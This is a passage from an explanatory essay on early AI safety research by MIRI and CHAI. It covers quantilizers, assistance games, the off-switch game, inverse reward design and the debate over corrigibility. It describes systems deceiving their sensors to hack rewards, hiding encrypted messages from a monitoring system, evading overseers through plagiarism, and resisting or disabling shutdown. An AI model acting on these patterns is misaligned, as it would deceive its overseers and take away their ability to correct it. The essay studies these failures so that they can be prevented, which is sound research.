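If H is finite and there is no noise, a simple algorithm meets both conditions. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. When the remaining hypotheses all give the same answer for a new input, the learner outputs that answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. When their answers differ, it outputs ⊥, observes the correct answer, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each ⊥ therefore removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.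 In the tank story, if one hypothesis classifies by type of tank and the other by brightness, they give the same answer for a Soviet tank in sunshine but different answers for an American tank in sunshine. Observing the correct answer for the American tank shows which hypothesis is right.

Li and colleagues gave the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is also there. With ten regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The algorithm can predict fights after at most 89 questions, while a learner that memorized the outcome for every group might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

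This guarantee does not require new inputs to resemble old ones. This matters because a system can change the data it receives. For example, Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned about the classifier.

However, the method works efficiently only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a small finite set or linear rules with few variables. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* also noted how hard it was to prove such results for anything more complicated. Even some rules that look simple are a problem, such as learning which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" when unsure and will finish after at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 conditions, that means at most 41 mistakes or roughly a million questions. Noise raises the number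 further. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the bias of a single coin is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), or 185 flips for an estimate within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

The method also assumes that the true hypothesis is in H. Taylor objected in her talk that the universe is too complicated to be among the hypotheses that any learner can hold. If every hypothesis in H is wrong, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the learner will output it without requesting a label. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the assumption in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, but Taylor and colleagues considered the number of labels this could require too high, because even for linear rules it could grow exponentially with the number of variables.

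Taylor was working on a Bayesian alternative. Suppose that the learner has a prior distribution Q over possible rules f, while the unknown true distribution is P. She assumed that Q contains a "grain of truth", meaning that for some number k and every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

So the learner may be badly wrong about which rules are likely, but it cannot come close to ruling out a rule that is in fact likely. Because P(f) ≤ k · Q(f), the expected harm from any way of acting is at most k times as large under P as under Q. If k is 1,000, a learner that keeps the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 by its own estimate will keep the true risk below 1 in 100. The learner may have to be extremely cautious to do so. Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a learner could avoid catastrophes and still perform well, at least in some settings, but the work was unfinished.

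### Robust human imitation

A system could also copy people's decisions instead of asking about the difficult ones. Taylor and colleagues considered giving a system the objective of doing what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. If the system optimized this objective correctly, the result should be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. They asked for a measurable objective on which better imitation always gets a higher score. In the formal version, a system receives questions in ordinary language and a large set of one person's previous answers, and must learn to answer as that person would.

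Generative adversarial networks were one candidate. A second system, B, tries to tell A's answers from the person's, and A learns to fool it. But this rewards A only for copying what B can detect. If B understands grammar but not content, A will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong. Taylor asked in her talk whether B would have to be smarter than A, and by how much, since a weaker B might miss subtle and very unhuman features of A's output. Nobody had worked out under what conditions the method would give a guarantee.

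Imitation might also be impractical. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. The definition of imitation also needs care, because a system trying to find out what a trusted person would have done might decide that the best way is to perform brain surgery on that person.

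### Informed oversight

A less demanding approach is to let the system choose its own actions and have a human overseer rate them. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that earns reward for writing original stories. It could plagiarize a novel and reword it enough to evade a text search, although a reader comparing the two books would see the resemblance at once. Even an overseer much more intelligent than the system might miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

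They also gave a less realistic example to show how serious the problem can be. System A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to ensure that A is not hiding messages to system C in the least significant bits of each picture, which should be random. If A encrypts its messages with C's public key, only C's private key can reveal them, so B has no effective way to tell those pictures from ones without messages, even if B is more intelligent than A.

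Following Paul Christiano, Taylor and colleagues suggested that the system output a report with each action. For a story, this could be a list of the works it draws on. The system would need an incentive to make the report informative even when that lowers the story's score. It was unclear what the report should contain in general, because a list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message or an offense nobody had considered. Someone at Taylor's talk also asked whether the report would raise the same concerns as the story.

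This problem differs from scalable oversight, where feedback takes too many resources to provide. Here feedback may be easy to provide, but the system may be complex and deceptive. Researchers had already developed ways to show which features of an input most influenced a classifier's decision. Taylor and colleagues thought these were a good first step, but none of them dealt with a system that could manipulate its supervisor.

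### Generalizable environmental goals

A reinforcement learner's reward depends on its sensors, which a capable system may be able to deceive. In the July paper's example, designers train a system to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. The system could put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. Better sensors would make this harder, but a more capable system might still manage it. Taylor and colleagues wanted to specify goals under which a system would place no value on deceiving its sensors, even if it could. They attributed the whole problem of reward hacking to the failure to specify such goals.

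Earlier work had described ideal agents with preferences about the world itself, but a designer would still have to say how to represent the world and which preferences were plausible to begin with. Taylor and colleagues sketched a way to do this for a system that learns its own model of the world. Let G be a state that certainly contains a sandwich, for example because the system watched a person put it there. Let φ be a function that summarizes any state s in a few numbers. The system then maximizes

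U(s) = −(distance between φ(s) and φ(G))

The difficulty is choosing φ. Suppose designers choose it to predict future observations well. State A, with a real sandwich, and state B, with the fake one, look the same now, but in B the system would see the printed paper if it moved the camera. Because A and B lead to different observations, φ(A) and φ(B) should differ, and the system should prefer the real sandwich.

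This fails for a third state, C, in which the system has connected its inputs to a virtual world that looks exactly like A whatever the system does, so its future observations can't distinguish C from A. Taylor and colleagues proposed using the past as well. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so φ for that earlier state should be far from φ(A). If φ can change only slightly from one moment to the next, φ(C) must also be far from φ(A). For example, if the distance was 10 beforehand and φ can change by at most 1 per step, φ(C) is at least 9 away from φ(A). But the limit applies only to single steps, so φ could still drift toward φ(A) after many steps in the virtual world. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach was worth exploring but did not claim that it would work.

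### Conservative concepts

Even a system with a goal about the real world may satisfy it in a bizarre way. The May announcement described a system that learns from 100 burritos and then has to make more. Very small burritos may still count as burritos and are cheaper to produce, so they would score better under most objectives.

The paper uses a set of 10,000 example screwdrivers to show why this is hard to prevent. The simplest description that fits the examples may include tiny screwdrivers, while the narrowest may lead the system to refuse to make any screwdriver because it cannot reproduce one of the originals exactly. A conservative concept would fall in between. Searching for the object that a classifier accepts most confidently makes the problem worse, because the search leads directly to the unusual cases on which classifiers are unreliable. Taylor mentioned a known example in which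 a tiny change to a picture of a panda caused a classifier to label it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Generative adversarial networks can instead be too strict. If the system cannot obtain the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, the second network can recognize every new one as an imitation.

In its July post, MIRI compared this problem with ambiguity identification, using the example of a cooking robot that finds the refrigerator nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks a person, while a conservative robot assumes that the cat is not food, since overlooking some foods is safer than including things that are not food. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether any general principle lay behind such intuitions. One possible definition was to accept only what an ambiguity identifier classifies as a clear case.

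### Impact measures

"Concrete Problems" had already proposed penalties for changing the environment more than a task requires. Taylor and colleagues focused on how to distinguish unwanted side effects from the consequences people want. If the task is to build a house for a homeless family, the system should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials, but it should allow the family's circumstances to improve.

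MIRI's agenda discusses a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to summarize the world in a few key features, compare their likely values under the system's plan with those under a baseline policy, and penalize the system for large differences. A family living in a new house for years would count as a large difference, so the system could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out.

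Taylor and colleagues suggested using causal models to exempt effects that result from achieving the goal. If the goal is to build a house for a family, the rule would exempt the family's better life, which follows from the house's existence, but not damage to the neighbors' houses. The rule is only approximate, because it would also exempt a later collapse caused by poor design and would not exempt the money spent on materials, a cost people would accept. Taylor and colleagues thought the system would also have to ask its operators about such effects.

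### Mild optimization and quantilizers

While an impact measure limits how much a system changes the world, mild optimization limits how hard the system pursues its goal. Taylor's talk gave the example of a robot whose ordinary plan has a 99.9% chance of producing a sandwich. Someone might switch the robot off before it finishes, and preventing people from interfering may raise the chance to 99.9999%. A robot that maximizes the probability of producing a sandwich will therefore prefer to prevent interference.

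The obvious remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough, but this does not rule out extreme plans. A system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a probability of 99.9% might first consider making as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass. It might also build a second system that maximizes, because that is an effective way to reach the threshold.

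In a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that samples from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions and does not pick the single best action. Let D be the trusted, or base, distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a according to the stated objective, and let q be a number between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer chooses as follows:

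1. It ranks all actions by U, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the list until the actions it has passed have a total probability of q under D.
3. It discards the rest and picks at random from the actions it kept, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

At q = 1, the system samples its actions from the base distribution D. As q approaches 0, it comes close to choosing the best action with nonzero probability under D.

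The actions that remain have a total probability of q, so the system has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses a, then Q(a) = D(a)/q for an action it keeps and 0 for one it discards. An action at the cutoff may keep only part of its probability. In every case,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed in a short lemma. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, some harm of zero or more that the designer left out of U. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

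Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, so this cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. The designer does not need to know what the cost is, because the proof requires only that c is never negative.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would cause a catastrophe. The person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from the 100 plans with the highest utility, so its chance of causing the catastrophe is 1 in 100 if the catastrophic plan is among them and zero otherwise. A maximizer will certainly cause the catastrophe if that plan ranks first.

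| q | Plans the system chooses from | Greatest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | certain |

No other rule with the same guarantee does better on the stated objective. A rule that gives some action a probability above D(a)/q breaks the guarantee if all of the hidden cost lies in that action. A quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows.

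The bound is useful only with a suitable base distribution D. Taylor and colleagues saw finding one as the main problem, because a random choice from D has to be safe while a choice from its top 1% has to solve the task. If only one in a million of a person's plans would succeed at a very difficult task, q has to be about one in a million. To keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 100, the risk under D would then have to be below 1 in 100 million.

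Taylor also identified a weakness involving repeated decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a particular action 10 times as likely as it was under D, so two independent decisions can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, and ten can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely. If each action causes harm separately, the total expected harm is still at most 10 times what it would be under D. That limit no longer applies when harm comes from a combination of individually harmless actions.

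The result also assumes that the designer has left only harms out of the objective. Ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits and harms that roughly balance, and a quantilizer might multiply the harms while losing the benefits. Carey proved that if the hidden part can be good or bad without limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. If possible losses are limited but possible gains are not, either copying or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. The essay *When to use quantilization* concluded that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where the person has expressed everything important in either the objective or the demonstrations.

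Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop but earned reward for leaning forward. A system that maximized this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. In a pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation, possibly because a trained system only approximates a quantilizer and learns from a limited sample of demonstrations.

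### Averting instrumental incentives

Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, keep itself running, and prevent people from changing its goal. Steve Omohundro had argued this in 2008, and Taylor and colleagues wanted to design systems without these incentives. MIRI had previously studied the part of this problem called corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by one's operators.

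Rewarding the system for shutting down when people want it to gives it a reason to make them want to, for instance by behaving alarmingly. Armstrong and others had tried to combine two objectives so that people could switch the system from one to the other without the system having an incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Taylor and colleagues added that the system should have an incentive to preserve people's ability to switch it, and should have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. No known design met all of these conditions.

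Systems that are uncertain about their goals and expect to learn them from people, as in CHAI's early research, would have some reason to be careful. Taylor and colleagues thought this could counteract the dangerous incentives but would not remove them. If such a system wrongly became confident that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might gather resources to give opiates to as many people as possible. They also considered a system that accepts shutdown because it accounts for the possibility that it is flawed. Simple versions require the system to model the ways it could be flawed, and that model may also be wrong.

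### Theorems and experiments

Most of the research Taylor and colleagues proposed involved finding definitions and proving guarantees. They asked, for example, what guarantees a KWIK learner could still offer if its hypotheses were neural networks, and which human tasks a system could imitate with statistical guarantees. They proposed few experiments. For conservative concepts, they suggested combining existing methods for compressing data and detecting anomalies, then looking for cases where the combined method fails. For mild optimization, they suggested building Atari-like games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, then comparing methods for getting a high score without using the glitches. They also said their proposal for environmental goals needed empirical study, but they did not design a test.

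Nearly all of the problems nevertheless involved classifiers, reinforcement learners or generative models, and Taylor and colleagues mostly built on published machine learning research. They also ruled out solutions that work in theory but require too many resources in practice. MIRI expected this work to attract more collaborators from machine learning than its research on logical uncertainty had. At the end of her talk, Taylor invited people with a strong background in mathematics or computer science to join.

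## CHAI's early program: machines uncertain about what people want

Uncertainty about goals was the main idea at CHAI, while it was one remedy among many in "Concrete Problems" and MIRI's agenda. Russell and his colleagues wanted machines that serve people's preferences but don't assume they already know what those preferences are.

Russell led the center. The other founding researchers were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Open Philanthropy, which supported the launch, listed topics the researchers might study, including how to infer values from sources such as text and video, how to handle goals that use partly defined terms such as "health" and "death", what human inconsistency implies, and how to make trade-offs among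 people.

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI more to build the field than to get any particular result. It expected an academic center to make it easier for researchers to take up AI safety, and it considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. He already had smaller grants, but Open Philanthropy believed he would not announce a center without substantial new money. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

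Russell's public statements and three papers from 2016 and 2017 show CHAI's early program more clearly than the list of possible topics does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author on all three papers, with Russell, Dragan and Abbeel as co-authors.

### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell uses the term "standard model of AI" for the usual approach, in which a machine optimizes an objective specified by a designer. He thinks the approach itself is mistaken, and that writing the objective more carefully would not fix it because the machine would still treat the objective as complete. Popular Science, in *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, quoted him as saying at CHAI's launch that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots would instead observe people and learn from them.

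*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) connects this objection to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The paper concludes that designers should build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" instead of giving them a specific purpose.

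Uncertainty about what a person wants changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can still learn more about it. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to someone, and the machine gives +10 a probability of 0.6. If the machine can never find out more, it may as well treat the action as worth the average, 2, and it will behave exactly like a machine that is sure of that value. To let machines learn what people want, CHAI's researchers treated what people do as evidence of it, whether they are carrying out a task, pressing an off switch or writing a reward function.

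### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop, infers a reward function from a person's behavior by assuming that the person acts effectively to maximize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that observes someone making coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be.

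The harder problem is that the method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee does not show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the heating plate.

Their solution was a game for two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now often call it an assistance game. It works as follows:

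1. Chance determines the starting state s of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human observes the actual value.
2. At each step, both players observe s and choose their actions, a_H and a_R.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and observe each other's action. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and both actions.
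4. They repeat this, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

The human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows, so both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. Nobody has to program either behavior as a goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which a human and a robot each take one turn making office supplies. The human makes two paper clips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paper clip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

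Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from this that the human prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore gives up 0.02 on the human's own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

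In total, the choice is between 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and 51 of each item, worth 51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and better than making two paper clips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So an expert performance is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that assumes it is watching one.

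An experiment tested the same idea in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each run, a simulated human moved around a grid while the robot inferred which places were valuable. The robot then started from a random place and collected reward by itself. In one condition, the human maximized its own reward, which could mean going straight to the best place and staying there. In the other, it gave up some reward to take a more informative route, such as one that visited two valuable places. Across 500 random reward functions, the informative routes led to significantly better results on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function.

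The robot learned best when it assumed that the human was fairly competent but not perfect. If it assumed random behavior, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect behavior, too many reward functions predicted the same route. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a similar limit for a robot that expects expert behavior. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal, the robot cannot become certain of the true goal from observing such an action.

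The teacher and learner in the navigation experiment were both programs, so the experiment is evidence that teaching can help this kind of algorithm, but not that people would teach this way. The theory of optimal play also assumes that someone can program both players to follow a coordinated plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". They showed that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, which makes the best plan much easier to compute than in most cooperative games with hidden information. Computing the plan could still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the difficulty by another exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

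### The off-switch game

Russell disagreed with people who argued that an AI system would not resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. He pointed out that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the machine's uncertainty about its goal could remove that reason.

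In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot has three options:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

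Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, even though its only aim is to maximize value for the human.

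Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot may have about U. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. The reasoning is the same as for the standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

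The proof works only if the human's choice carries information about U. If the human flipped a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth 1 on average, and the robot would do better to act immediately, which is worth 2. A robot that modeled human intervention as a random event would have no reason to allow it.

Real people are somewhere in between. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, which is 6 − 10e. This exceeds the 2 from acting immediately only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p, meaning the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot is.

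| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a rational human | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Best choice with the fallible human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

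Δ = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot has more reason to defer if it is more uncertain and if the human's choice depends more strongly on U. It has less reason if it already has a strong view and expects the human to overrule it often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a robot should sometimes not defer. They wrote that it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car to offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler on the way to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

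Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing actions, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The researchers inferred that oversight would probably be harder to secure as a system's decisions became more complex.

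The game also lasts only one decision, and the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from that source, and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this as an important limitation and left longer games and errors in the robot's model to future work.

### Inverse reward design

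Designers usually write a reward function, even if they cannot write a perfect one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her function does not penalize lava, so a robot that took the function literally might drive straight through it.

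The method starts from a model of how Alice chooses. Let w* be her true reward function, w the one she writes, and M the training environment that she has in mind. The probability that she writes w is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward that a robot would collect in M if it optimized w, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. She is therefore likely to write a function that works well in M by her own standards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to reason backward from w to the probable values of w*. Since M contains no lava, a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior there, so what Alice wrote gives the robot no information about lava. The robot will be most uncertain about the things Alice did not consider.

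This uncertainty also has to affect the robot's plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route around the lava is worth 5 and a shortcut across it is worth 7 plus the value of crossing lava, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is still worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximized the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions. In the worst case the shortcut is worth −3, so the robot goes around.

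An exact calculation would require the robot to consider every reward function Alice could have written and work out how a robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested two approximations. One used a random sample of alternative functions. The other treated the behavior that the written function produced in the training environment as a demonstration by Alice, and applied inverse reinforcement learning to it.

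The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. In two simple versions, the robot received direct indicators of the terrain type. One tested side effects, since Alice's function gave no useful information about lava. The other tested a form of reward hacking. Two sensors had agreed during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written function literally.

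Two harder versions described each square with 50 numbers and had no indicator for lava. In one, the designer fitted a reward function to these numbers using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the results were much like those in the simple versions. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and targets, and based the reward on its output. All the methods did worse in this version, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

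These results show that the same inference can reduce two of the problems in "Concrete Problems", at least in a small artificial world. But the cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually do better to ask the designer. They also assumed that a simple weighted sum could describe the true reward, and that the robot's initial beliefs gave some probability to a function close to the true one. If the initial beliefs ruled out every such function, the robot could be confidently wrong. MIRI had already published a similar objection to the off-switch game.

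### The dispute over uncertainty and corrigibility

Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI, raised the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which MIRI announced that August as a response to "The Off-Switch Game". Carey accepted the theorems about robots with correct beliefs. He considered what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in the part of the model that the robot is certain about.

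In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Normally the robot learns about θ from the human's instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and however much it learns about θ. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9.

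Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot also calculates that continuing is worth more than shutting down. Carey then examined several repairs:

- The programmers can hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The human can now get an average of 0.9, by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys.
- If the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where people can switch it off, the faulty robot will do so, and the large loss returns.
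- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot obey, but it also makes a working robot shut down, so the robot accomplishes nothing.
- A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly. It fails if avoiding the switch is slightly beneficial, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

Together, these cases violate all four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and others set out in 2015. A corrigible system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it or to press it itself. It should also create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

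Carey also criticized a safeguard that Smitha Milli and others at Berkeley had proposed. Their robot follows instructions at first, and keeps following them permanently if its model predicts the human's choices poorly. Carey imagined a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The model would appear to predict the human perfectly, so the robot would stop following instructions and might then always take the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown instructions forever.

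More generally, Carey argued that people need an off switch most when other precautions have failed, so it should not depend on the robot's beliefs being free of serious errors. To be uncertain about everything that might matter, a robot would have to reason about all possible worlds and values, which is not computationally feasible. Carey preferred a small shutdown module that programmers could rigorously verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so he was not rejecting CHAI's framework.

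Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and they had listed errors in its model as a topic for future work. Carey's main point is that programmers are much more likely to get a small shutdown module right than a complete model of human values. One can reply that any design, including one with a shutdown module, fails if its programmers make a bad enough mistake, but this does not answer his point about which mistake is more likely.

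In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave, who were sympathetic to assistance games, found that the result was sensitive to other assumptions as well. They imagined an off-switch game with two possible actions and 100 rounds. If the human responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot learns that the proposed action is harmful. But it has 99 rounds left, and may gain more by staying on and proposing the other action. Giving the human a third response, "wait", fixes this, because a human who says "shut down" must then consider both actions harmful.

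Freedman and Gleave also considered human mistakes, which become more likely as plans get longer, and the burden of giving feedback, which will sometimes lead a sensible robot to act without asking. But the robots in their examples usually failed by waiting or seeking more information, and were unlikely to carry out a plan that a human had just rejected. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter replied that human mistakes were less of a problem than errors in the robot's model of the human, because a robot that accurately models those mistakes can allow for them. This argument supports Carey's focus on errors in the robot's model.

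Another objection is that the robot may lose its reason to defer as it learns. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, people tell an AI system to let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it does not. The system may do even better by first learning what they know, and then it no longer has this reason to defer. The table above shows the same effect. Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfectly rational human, and it loses by deferring to a fallible one.

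If the robot has learned the right values, this does no harm. If its initial beliefs or its model of people were wrong, it may have become certain of the wrong values, and people can no longer rely on it to accept correction. Defenders of CHAI's approach can say that any method of learning values has to get both the initial beliefs and the model of people right. Critics expect designers to get them wrong, and want corrigibility as a safeguard that still works when they do. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said MIRI was skeptical because nobody knew how to build such a system for a superintelligence at all, and because nobody would know how to do it correctly.

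The critics have the better argument about shutdown. Uncertainty protects people only while the robot's model allows for the mistake it is actually making, and the off-switch theorem does not guarantee that the model will. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction without special programming for it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again found that uncertainty about the human's utility is necessary for this, but it may not be sufficient. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead made deference and preserving access to the switch separate objectives that take priority over the task, so the system's willingness to defer does not have to come from uncertainty about the task.

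## Where the three programs agreed and where they parted

Carey and CHAI's researchers were working on the same problem, which is why he could argue with them in such detail. Much of the rest of the three programs overlaps too. MIRI released its machine learning agenda in July 2016 with a chart that matched the new problems with those in its 2014 agenda and in "Concrete Problems". An equals sign means that two agendas use different names for the same problem, and a tilde (~) means that two problems are similar, sometimes only very roughly.

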